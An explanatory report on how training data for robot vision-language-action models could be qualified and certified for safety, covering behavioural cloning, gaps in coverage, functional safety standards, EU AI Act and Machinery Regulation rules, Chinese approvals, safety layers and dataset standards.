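# Qualified training data for robot foundation models and how it could be certified for safety

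## Robot foundation models, their training data and what certification means

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that can control robots in many tasks, often after further training for one of them. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learned control with classic automatic control, where engineers write a mathematical model of the system and then design a controller for one specific task. Classic control works well in structured, predictable places, but every new task requires new programming. A VLA learns its movements from recorded robot and human behaviour instead of having them programmed, so anyone who wants to know why the robot moves as it does will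 soon need to examine the recordings.

Safety assessors have decades of experience with programmed controllers and electronic safety devices, but much less with training data. The term "qualified data" comes from nuclear licensing, where it roughly means data with records showing that it is fit for a stated use. As of December 2026, no law or published standard appears to define the term for robots.

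### From web images to one robot on one site

Training usually starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can describe a picture or answer questions about it. The network can already link the word "pallet" to the look of a pallet, but it hasn't been trained on movement. Psiris and colleagues point out that web collections contain no robot actions, no time-varying sensor streams and no interaction with the physical world. Developers therefore continue the training on episodes, which are recorded attempts at tasks, often pooled from several kinds of robot. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set from the robot and tasks it will be used for. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026), traces the approach to Google's RT-2 of 2023, which represented robot movements as text tokens so that a vision-language model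 could output them like words.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes how one recent model was built and trained. The team attached a smaller network that generates movements to an existing vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. They trained the pair on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people had recorded with handheld grippers and cameras, with no robot present. Labelling that much material by hand was impractical, so another vision-language model captioned each fixed-length segment with what had changed in the scene. The team then used about 10,000 further hours of data, mostly from the company's own robots, to adapt the model to real robot arms and to the kind of command a person would give. For four difficult new tasks, they fine-tuned it on an average of less than 10 hours of data per task. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's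 π0.5 model.

Measured in hours, the data for a new task made up less than one part in ten thousand of the robot-style data used to train the model. Fine-tuning comes last and probably has more influence than its share suggests, but an assessor who examined only the local data would miss nearly all of the training data.

A VLA is a policy π(A | I, ℓ, q). Given camera images I, an instruction ℓ and the robot's state q (joint positions, gripper opening), it assigns probabilities to possible values of A, a "chunk" of the next few movements. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, on average over the dataset. Developers often minimise a numerical error between predicted and recorded movements instead, with much the same effect.

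The training objective is an average, so a rare situation affects it only in proportion to its frequency, even when that situation matters for safety. If 5 of 100,000 training segments show a person crouching, a model can get all 5 wrong and its score will barely change. The error also measures only distance from the recorded movement, not harm, so the objective penalises a two-centimetre deviation equally beside a carton and beside a hand.

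### What one episode contains

Usually, a person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while the system records. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how the recording is split into training examples, each of which pairs the robot's state and the camera images at one moment with the action that followed. The model predicts the action, for instance as joint angles, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and the recorded action. This method is called behavioural cloning because the model learns to imitate the operator.

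An episode can also include the instruction, contact forces, touch signals, the operator's inputs and whether the attempt succeeded. The streams have to share a clock. If the camera record lags the arm record by a tenth of a second and the arm moves at one metre per second, every image shows the arm ten centimetres from its recorded position. The numbers also can't be interpreted without knowing which machine they came from. Presumably for this reason, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) puts a line of text before every training sample naming the robot platform, arm configuration, control frequency and prediction horizon.

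Behavioural cloning can work without a record of what a safety assessor would look for first, which is whether a person was nearby, how close they were and what posture they were in. Unless somebody records this information separately, it exists only in the pixels of the camera images.

### Where the episodes come from

Teleoperated data match the robot's real abilities because the robot produced them. They are also expensive, since each hour takes a robot and a person. Potter says that the controls are clunky, that operators often get no touch feedback, and that, as far as he understands, only a fraction of what they record proves useful. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes teleoperated data as highly redundant and concentrated on a narrow slice of tasks and places. Such data also tend to lack examples of a person in the path of the arm, because a recording crew has good reason not to put a colleague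 there.

Autonomous runs, in which the robot records its own attempts, take less labour and show the model's actual mistakes. But a failed run does not contain the right movement. Kadam and Parsa report that developers make failed runs usable by giving the model a rating of each episode or action, and that RECAP, a prominent method for learning from deployment, still relies on experts to intervene. Autonomous runs also cover only situations that the current model's actions lead to.

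Human video is plentiful and varied, but it carries no robot commands or contact forces. Handheld grippers capture the motion of the gripper but not of the arm and base that will later carry it. Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous scenes without hurting anyone, but it may not match reality. According to Kadam and Parsa, few works measure how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot. Simulated workers also crouch only in the ways the simulation's designers thought of.

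The data that developers discard also matters. In fine-tuning, *Qwen-VLA* kept only navigation episodes that ended in success. Xiaomi removed idle segments so that the model would not learn from uninformative stretches. Both choices make sense for teaching skill, but such filters could remove the behaviour that a safety case needs, because a robot that has stopped for a person is idle and is not completing its task.

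### The crouching worker

For example, a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and one arm might move cartons between shelves in aisles where people also work. Nearly all the people in its training data are standing or walking. If a worker crouches behind a half-empty pallet, with only a shoulder and part of the back visible, the robot has to stop its arm before it swings through that space.

The robot may recognise a crouching person and still not stop, because hardly any recorded movement links that sight to stopping. The web images from the first stage of training surely include crouching people, and a developer could argue that the model will recognise one and carry over what it learned about people on their feet. That might be right, but the nearest evidence gives it only weak support. In tests of π0.5 that Kadam and Parsa summarise, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the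 robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Those tests were about household chores, so they do not settle the matter for people.

Firmer evidence shows that small changes of scene can make a capable model fail. Kadam and Parsa describe a benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which two well-known VLAs that had scored above 90% on the standard version fell to 0% when testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model still scored 38% on one group of tasks. These are simulated tabletop tasks and don't measure accident rates, but the results show that a high average score is poor evidence of how a model will handle an unusual case.

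Splitting control between two components helps only in part. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes pairing a large controller with a safety module that produces the final action and is small enough to verify mathematically. According to the paper, corner cases and rarely visited situations may still get too little training signal to guarantee safe behaviour everywhere. Most VLAs also work from the current images alone, so their input no longer includes a worker who walked behind the pallet two seconds ago.

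### Force, speed and falling

A robot's wrong movement does its damage at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence does harm only when someone acts on it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that the consequences of a wrong movement are physically irreversible. There is also little time to correct one. Large VLAs run at a few hertz, and at three new plans per second, an arm moving at one metre per second travels about 33 centimetres between plans.

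Yang and colleagues collect three cases that illustrate the physical harm robot errors can cause. A Unitree H1 humanoid lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. A former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that its humanoids could strike with more than double the force needed to fracture an adult skull. A self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after its perception software misinterpreted the situation and its planner made it pull over instead of staying put. The taxi case is the most instructive for robots in general because pulling over is normally cautious, but an upstream error made it harmful. Nobody has traced any of the three cases to a gap in training data.

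Cutting the power is the last resort for stopping an arm bolted to the floor, but it may make a walking robot fall. *Beyond the Collision*, a safety vendor's article in Machine Design, warns that the fall could be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the physics is not in dispute. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade audience that the industry lacked even a basic emergency-stop button. The warehouse robot stays upright when stopped because it has wheels, but if the same arm were on legs, the robot would have to perform a movement correctly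 in order to stop.

### Functional safety and the safety case

In its overview of the standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A safety function is a specific action that controls a hazard. IEC's example is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. For the warehouse robot, a safety function might be to stop the moving arm within a fixed fraction of a second when any part of a person is within one metre of it. Detecting any part of a person is harder than measuring the pressure in a vessel.

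How reliable a safety function must be depends on the risk. IEC 61508 grades reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that by ten, up to 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to about once in 800 years. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), known as ISO 13849-1, instead uses five performance levels (PLs), from a to e, and the designer estimates the risk to find the level a function requires. Both scales rate safety functions. A dataset performs no action, so it cannot have a SIL or PL of its own and can at most be evidence about a function that does perform one.

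Whether the VLA's training data count as safety evidence depends on the design. ISO 13849-1 covers only the safety-related parts of a control system, which may be separate from the ordinary controls. If a dedicated device detects people and stops the arm, the arm will still stop even if the VLA is mediocre at noticing crouching workers. Agility is taking this approach with its humanoid Digit, which will have its own safe human detection system on NVIDIA hardware and software. This design is stronger and reduces the problem, but if the detector is itself a trained network, the same questions apply to its data.

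IEC also separates random hardware failures, such as a worn part, from systematic failures, which include wrong specifications, omitted requirements and software errors. A gap in training data behaves like a systematic failure because every copy of the robot has it from the first day, and so does an identical model running as a backup. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, 44% of which were caused primarily by faulty specification. The sample is small and comes from process plant and machinery, not learned control, but a dataset partly serves as a specification, so the warning applies to training data too.

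A safety case brings all this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the warehouse, the top claim might be that the arm will not injure anyone in the aisles where it works. Claims about detection, stopping distance and maintenance would support it, each with its own evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) already applies this approach to these models, with reusable argument templates developed around the driving system SimLingo. Training data would support one claim in such an argument, for example that the detector has been trained on enough examples of crouching people in the warehouse's own lighting. Tests on the finished robot would also have to support that claim.

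### Checking, qualifying and certifying

People who sell or buy robot data tend to run four different acts together.

Checking data means looking for faults in the files, such as missing frames, unsynchronized clocks or wrong labels. Robotics Center's *What Makes Robot Data Learning-Ready* calls data that pass "learning-ready" and requires them to be time-consistent, calibration-aware, well documented and validated. A dataset can meet all four conditions and still lack examples that matter for safety, such as a crouching worker.

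Nuclear engineers have qualified data for decades. The Yucca Mountain Project's 1989 procedure, *Qualification of Data or Data Analyses*, defines qualification as "a formal process intended to provide a desired level of confidence" that data suit their intended use. It was written for older measurements that scientists wanted to use in licensing a waste repository. It allows four methods, alone or combined: corroborating data, confirmatory tests, peer review, and proof that the original work ran under an equivalent quality programme. Two independent reviewers weigh the evidence for and against. *Achieving Quality Compliance for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactor Metallic Fuels Information* (Honma, 2016) describes a later version for reactor licensing, in which a team can find data qualified, approve them for limited use or reject them. The finding applies to one specific end use, so data qualified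 for teaching a robot to grasp cartons would need a new judgement before anyone relied on them to teach it to stop near people.

The nuclear precedent has a limit, because the two kinds of data are used differently. An engineer puts a rock measurement into a calculation that others can follow. Robot episodes are used to train a network, and nobody can tell from the episodes how that network will behave. Even if qualification can show that the right data was used, testing is still the only way to find out what the robot does.

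Certifying a process means that an independent body confirms how an organisation works. Defined.ai, which sells robot training data, advertises certificates to ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001 on its page *Robotics AI*. These standards cover the management of information security, privacy and AI. An auditor who grants the certificates has examined the company's management system, but has not assessed any given episode in the data, let alone a robot trained on it.

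Certifying a product means that an independent body states that a particular machine or component meets specified requirements. Much useful work stops short of that. For example, NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes an inspection lab that checks how partners have integrated the company's safety system and helps them prepare for independent certification. The lab is accredited, which confirms that it has "the competence and impartiality" to evaluate such systems, according to the head of the American National Standards Institute, quoted in Tech Briefs' *NVIDIA Announces Industry's First Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*. This accreditation applies to the lab rather than to the products it inspects. The legal requirements for a finished robot are a separate matter.

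No settled "qualified data framework" for robots combines these acts, though several proposals come close. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes diverse training data, documented composition and automatic checks for coverage gaps among its criteria for industrial readiness. *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that governments should require certification before deployment, covering the sorts of data developers used and the domains in which the system should operate. Neither explains how an assessor would decide whether a dataset is good enough for a given safety function. A framework that did so would need a stated intended use, evidence of coverage, measures of quality, a record of provenance, control of later changes and an assessment by someone independent of the developer. The content of each part would differ from site to site. For example, the requirements for a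 robot that delivers meals in a hospital would be unlikely to include workers crouching behind pallets. The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), warns that a single uniform standard for data quality is rarely sufficient.

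## What European and Chinese rules require and what robot certificates cover

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest in European law to defining good training data. It has not applied directly to robots since July 2026, because they count as machinery. Robot makers must instead follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires an independent assessment of some learned safety functions but, so far, only a general description of the data used to develop them.

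### What Article 10 asks of data

Article 10 applies to "high-risk" AI systems that developers train on data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires developers to manage training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. This basic duty covers the data's origin and collection, and all later labelling, cleaning and enrichment. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to represent, judge whether there are enough data, look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

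For the warehouse robot, such a record might show that another model wrote the captions, that a filter removed idle segments, and that hardly any episodes contain a crouching person. The developer would have to say how to fill that last gap.

Data sets must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, as well as complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Act does not quantify "sufficiently". In its short summary above the legal text, the European Commission leaves out "to the best extent possible" and calls for data that are free of errors. No collection of 100,000 hours of robot recordings could meet that standard, but the summary has no legal force.

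Error-free data would not protect the crouching worker. If an operator swings the arm past a crouching colleague while recording an episode, the episode can have correct frames and labels and still teach the robot to do the same. Representative data matter more here. Article 10 requires data sets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, and that surely includes the way people bend and crouch in the aisles. But the article lets several data sets meet the requirements in combination, so a developer could argue that web images of crouching people make up for their absence from the episodes, although the evidence for this is weak.

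### How machinery left the Act's direct rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act annex that lists product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply, and the sector's own law has to set the substantive requirements. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

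This was a late change. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) notes that the original proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation. The department wrote the memorandum because the machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland.

In exchange, the European Union's legislators told the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within two months, and can extend that period by two more. The new requirements must reflect the "relevant requirements" of the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10, as well as the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

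The words "relevant" and "reflect" leave the Commission some discretion. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects that the Commission might not repeat an AI Act requirement where the Machinery Regulation already deals with the risk. The Machinery Regulation has no rule on data quality, so something like Article 10 will probably carry over, though the wording may differ.

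The list of what the Commission must carry over omits a useful provision in Article 25 of the AI Act. It requires the supplier of an AI model and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, and the Digital Omnibus strengthened it. Robot makers often fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, and they would need this help to account for the earlier data. The Act's separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models may cover part of the need. Otherwise, robot makers will have to secure access to the records by contract.

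### Which learned safety functions need an outside assessor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it conforms. An annex lists the exceptions in two parts.

Part A lists the products that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Two of its six entries concern learned safety functions. The first covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The second covers machines with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately, and requires assessment "in respect only of those systems". A learned person detector sold as a unit would fall under the first entry,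 and a robot whose maker built in such a detector would fall under the second.

Part B includes protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. A manufacturer may assess these itself only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. A conventional laser scanner can therefore reach the market without a notified body, but a learned detector doing the same job needs one. The reason given in the recitals of the Machinery Regulation is that learned systems have characteristics "such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" that may make harm more likely and more severe. If a notified body has already assessed a detector sold separately, a robot does not need a second certificate just because it contains that detector.

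All of this depends on what "self-evolving" means. Most trained detectors are frozen before sale and learn nothing afterwards. According to the recitals, the rule should not apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but it isn't really programmed in that sense, since nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Intertek (2025), a certification company, interprets the rule as covering behaviour learned during training as well as behaviour learned in use. Intertek sells assessments and gains from a broad reading, but this reading also fits the reasons in the recitals better, because a frozen network is just as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning.

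The Commission's guidance on the Machinery Regulation is unfinished and will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports industry complaints that the meaning of the entry on built-in systems remains unclear. Its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* follows the Commission's work on the guidance. As of November 2026, the Commission had released chapters on cybersecurity, seating, vibration and power lines, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions. Several industry associations had asked for the third-party requirement to start at least 24 months after the guidance settles the topic, but the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this.

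The narrow reading, under which a frozen network is not "self-evolving", would make the most difference for detectors that a robot maker builds in. A detector sold separately is still a protective device under Part B, and without suitable harmonised standards it would still need a notified body. A built-in detector is not a separate product, so it would not be on the list, and the robot maker could assess it without a notified body.

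### When the future data rules would reach a robot

The Article 10 requirements will be added to the Machinery Regulation only for high-risk AI. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine is of a type that requires third-party assessment. This includes machines whose manufacturers may avoid the outside assessor by following harmonised standards.

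A vision-language-action model could well qualify as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus excludes AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but it includes AI "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". A model that controls a robot arm moving through an aisle where people work seems to fit the latter description.

The requirement for third-party assessment is harder to meet. A warehouse robot is not itself on the Machinery Regulation's list, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interprets the high-risk definition as excluding unlisted products. On that reading, the future data rules would not apply to a robot with a VLA and a conventional scanner, regardless of how its maker had trained the VLA.

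Adding a learned detector to the same robot puts the machine on the list. The detector's data would then fall under the new rules. The VLA's data might too, since the VLA would then be a component whose failure endangers people in a machine that requires third-party assessment. However, the limiting words "in respect only of those systems" suggest that the rules would not cover the VLA's data. The question will probably stay open until the delegated act or the guidance settles it. The department thinks relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold.

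### What the technical file must say about data

Every manufacturer has to compile a technical file, and a notified body works largely from it. For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the Machinery Regulation requires the file to describe, "where appropriate", the general characteristics, capabilities and limitations of the system and of the data, development, testing and validation processes. This is the only item in the list of contents that concerns data used in development. One accurate page could satisfy it, and the file need not give the number of episodes, their origin or the conditions they leave out, although an assessor may well ask for these details.

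Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. This power works better for conventional software than for learned software. The regulation defines source code as written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and the millions of numbers in a trained network are not. The network's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure, which the regulation does not list as things authorities may request in the same way.

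Other requirements concern data less directly. Manufacturers must identify data that are critical for compliance and protect them against corruption, which would certainly cover the trained network and arguably the data used to retrain it. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and these records must be kept for a year. The machine must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep the log for five years. Investigators could use these records to find out what a detector decided on the day of an accident and which version was running, but not which episodes it had been trained on.

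### Whether machinery has a gap until 2028

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the ETUC put the unions' case most fully in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They imagine a forklift with an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has any record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that taking machinery out of the AI Act temporarily leaves such systems without equivalent AI-specific rules, including rules on data governance.

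Other union bodies have objected. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, calls the outcome "a major regulatory gap for industrial AI systems". In an earlier statement, which the Estonian union body EAKL reposted as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), ETUC argued that the change was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

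EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the legislators say they aim to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them. The general health and safety requirements continue to apply in full, and manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

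The official text weakens the unions' case on timing. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for all AI in products covered by Annex I, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 10 would have begun to apply to it on the same date by which the delegated act must apply. The postponement deprived workers of a year of protection, but the move to Section B adds no further delay if the Commission meets that deadline. If the Commission is late, no requirements take effect automatically, whereas Article 10 would have done so under Section A.

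The general requirements are also stronger than the unions' account suggests. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation forbids errors in control logic that lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving machine may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A brake that cannot recognise a person behind boxes could breach these rules whatever data its maker used. But the rules do not specify what evidence about data would show that the maker has achieved the required result. The recording duty also addresses only part of the forklift example, because its records are only for proving conformity when a competent authority asks for them. This rule gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them.

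AI Act standards offer limited help in the interim. Under the Digital Omnibus, a system that follows them is presumed to conform to the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems", but the delegated act that will add those requirements need not apply until 2028. The standards are also late, and the European one for dataset quality, prEN 18284, is still a draft. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. That seems right for data in particular. Between January 2027 and the delegated act, possibly about eighteen months, a manufacturer will have to prevent harm but will have no specific legal duty to show that its training data were representative.

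### The Beijing approvals

In June 2026, Chinese authorities approved two embodied AI models (models that control a physical body, such as a robot's) in Beijing. Approving a model sounds closer to certifying a learned controller than anything in European law, so it matters what the regulator examined.

China's main procedure for approving AI models is registration under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. The measures require providers to obtain training data lawfully, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. The security assessment that accompanies registration deals mostly with the content a model produces. If the two models went through this procedure, which seems likely, the regulator considered their training data and in that respect went further than European machinery law does today. But it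 would have considered whether the data were lawful and acceptable in content, not whether they included enough examples of people near moving arms. Registration also does not involve measuring how fast a robot stops.

The approvals should therefore not count as evidence of physical safety unless the regulator publishes an examination of force, speed or detection of people. They do show that a state can require a review of training data before allowing a model to be offered.

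### What existing certificates cover

Where a notified body is involved, the usual route is EU type-examination. Under the Machinery Regulation, the body studies the technical file, examines a specimen of the machine and carries out or commissions tests. If the design meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate, valid for at most five years, that lists the machine type, any standards applied and any conditions. For a learned detector, the body would assess hardware and software together, and would look at training data only as far as the file describes it or the body asks about it. The body also writes an evaluation report, but may release it only with the manufacturer's agreement. A warehouse operator who buys the robot can therefore see from the certificate that the type conforms without learning whether anyone checked how many crouching workers appear in the training data.

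Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's safety system, combines hardware, software and the accredited inspection lab described earlier. Neither the lab's accreditation nor its inspections certify the data used to train a partner's detector.

Agility is building Digit's human detection on this system. The detector is part of the robot and Agility does not sell it separately, so if it is a trained network, it would fall under the Machinery Regulation's entry for built-in systems, at least on the broad reading of "self-evolving". A notified body would then have to examine it before Digit could go on sale in the EU with that function. A safety certificate for the computer it runs on would not replace that examination, because it can show that the chip detects its own faults but not that the detector was trained well.

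The same caution applies to any product advertised as certified AI-based person detection. The certificate may cover the camera, the processor, the development process or the complete function of detecting a person and stopping the machine. Only a certificate for the complete function provides much evidence about whether the worker is safe, and it applies only under the stated conditions of use, such as distance, lighting and posture.

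| Document | Hardware | Software | Process | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type-examination certificate | Yes, with tests on a specimen | Yes, as part of the design | Limited to what the technical file describes | A general description, where appropriate |
| Manufacturer's own declaration of conformity | Yes, on its sole responsibility | Yes, on its sole responsibility | Yes, for production | The same general description, with no outside check |
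| Inspection by NVIDIA's lab | Integration of the safety system | Integration of the safety system | Preparation for certification | No certificate for a partner's data |
| Safety certificate for a processor | Yes | Only software named in the certificate | Usually, for development of the processor | No |
| Defined.ai's ISO certificates | No | No | Yes, for management of security, privacy and AI | No judgement on individual episodes |
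| Chinese registration of a generative AI service | No | Mostly the content the model produces | Partly | Lawful origin and acceptable content |

None of these documents certifies that a set of robot episodes is good enough for a stated safety function.

### Certifying the safety layer instead of the data

Many engineers would say that robots do not need such a certificate. They would put a conventional safety layer between the VLA and the motors. The layer passes on the VLA's movement commands only while the arm stays within limits on speed, force and distance from people. An assessor certifies the layer and assumes the VLA may send any command, including bad ones, so the limits apply regardless of how the VLA was trained.

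The required distance shows why this is attractive. A simplified form of the usual calculation is

d = (v_h + v_r) · t_r + v_h · t_s + b + m

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed, t_r the time the layer needs to react, t_s the time the arm needs to stop, b the braking distance and m a margin for measurement error and reach. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Take an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a steady stop in 0.3 seconds, during which the arm travels another 0.15 metres. Without the margin, the distance is 0.26 + 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, so a layer that triggers at one metre has 11 centimetres to spare. If the robot relied on a VLA that made three new plans per second, the reaction time alone could be a third of a second and the distance would grow to about 1.5 metres, even if the VLA recognised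 every person.

No term in the formula depends on the VLA's training data, and an engineer can measure every term except the walking speed, which is set to a cautious conventional value. This makes the formula far more practical than testing alone, which would take an impractical number of trials to show that a large network almost never fails.

The layer also makes updates easier. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures of certain kinds. Whoever makes such a change must have the affected part assessed again. A warehouse that fine-tunes the VLA on its own cartons but leaves the scanner and limits unchanged would usually not be making a substantial modification. If the safety case depended on the VLA itself, it would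 have to be reopened for every new batch of training episodes.

But the formula works only if the layer can locate the person. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam but does not identify the object. That is enough for a vehicle that should keep away from everything. An arm that moves cartons has to reach them while keeping away from people, so it cannot rely on a scanner that stops it one metre from any object. The crouching worker is the hard case because the arm needs to reach the half-empty pallet in front of them. To let the arm approach the pallet but not the shoulder behind it, the layer has to distinguish people from goods, which usually requires a trained network.

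The operator can get around this by fencing the aisle, keeping people out while the arm works, or making the arm so slow and soft that contact does no harm. Each option sacrifices some of the flexibility the operator bought the robot for, and a soft arm doesn't help much if the carton it carries weighs 20 kilograms.

If the safety layer contains a learned detector, the assessor still has to judge the quality of its training data, but this is a much smaller task than judging 100,000 hours of mixed manipulation. The assessor can check whether the detector has learned from enough people, in enough postures, behind enough kinds of obstacle, in the lighting of the warehouse where it will be used. The detector has one job, and the right answer for each image is easy to define. The EU follows much the same logic in singling out learned safety functions for third-party assessment.

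The other reply concerns harms that have little to do with speed or distance. Suppose a robot in a canteen kitchen hands a cook a hot pan. The layer must allow this, because a handover is meant to bring the robot within reach of a person. The arm moves slowly, with low force and within every limit, but the cook takes the pan by the hot side and is burned. In the warehouse, the arm might stack cartons badly and drive away, and the stack might fall on somebody ten minutes later. In both cases the harm comes from the choice of action, which the VLA learned from its data.

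The conventional layer can have a separate rule for each hazard that somebody has thought of. For example, a thermal sensor could block the handover of anything above a set temperature, and a weight limit could rule out dangerous stacks. But a general-purpose robot might also hand over a knife blade-first or pour cleaning fluid into a cup, and rules for such cases soon depend on recognising objects and what they are for, which again requires learned perception. Requiring a defined task space helps because a manufacturer can exclude hot pans and knives, and a narrower list of tasks strengthens the case for certifying only the conventional layer.

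A legged robot has to move in order to stop safely, and if it learned that movement, its training data also matter for safety.

For the warehouse robot, it probably makes sense to certify the layer, closely examine the data behind any learned detector in it, and require less of the VLA's own data. The safety case would still need evidence about badly stacked cartons and other hazards that the layer cannot catch, and part of that evidence would have to come from what the VLA learned. Current European law would require the manufacturer to prevent those hazards but would probably not set a specific test for the VLA's training data. This approach is harder to justify for the canteen robot, because many of its dangerous actions would not break any of the layer's limits.

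## Published and draft standards for robot datasets

An assessor judging the training data for a learned person detector would normally look for a standard that defines good data. Several standards cover machine learning data in general, China has published some for robot data, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one for humanoid robots. They deal mainly with record-keeping and file quality. None of them appears to specify how much data a given safety function needs or which situations the data should cover.

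### General measures of data quality

The main international series is ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, whose five main parts appeared in 2024 and 2025. Part 2 provides the measures, including accuracy, completeness and consistency, which come from older database standards, and balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, which matter more for machine learning. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality from first specification to retirement, and Part 4 gives guidance on processes such as labelling.

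Many of the measures are ratios. If 200 of 10,000 episodes lack a force reading, that field is 98% complete, and an assessor can recompute the figure from the files. Representativeness is harder to measure, because somebody first has to list what the data should represent. If the warehouse detector's developer lists "person" as a single condition, the data score 100% because they contain people. A more careful developer lists four postures, three levels of light and two degrees of concealment, which makes 24 combinations. If the same data contain only 15 of them, the score falls to 62.5%.

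The series lets each organisation set both the list and the acceptable score. This makes sense because banks and hospitals use the series too, but it means a developer can follow every step of the process and still accept data that includes no crouching workers.

### The European draft

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18284 to support the data requirements in Article 10 of the AI Act. The draft covers governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the independence of test data.

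Assessors need the raw data to check whether a filter for idle segments also removed protective stops, because otherwise they have only the developer's description of the filter. A fixed release shows which version the developer trained on, and maintenance rules matter whenever the warehouse adds new episodes.

Independent test data are harder to obtain for robots than for many other uses of machine learning. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images, but they may all show the same aisle and the same three workers. If a developer splits the images at random into training and test sets, almost every test image will have a nearly identical training image, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The detector can then score well even if it only recognizes those three people. To measure how well it detects other workers, the developer has to exclude all images of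 certain people, or from certain days or sites, from the training set.

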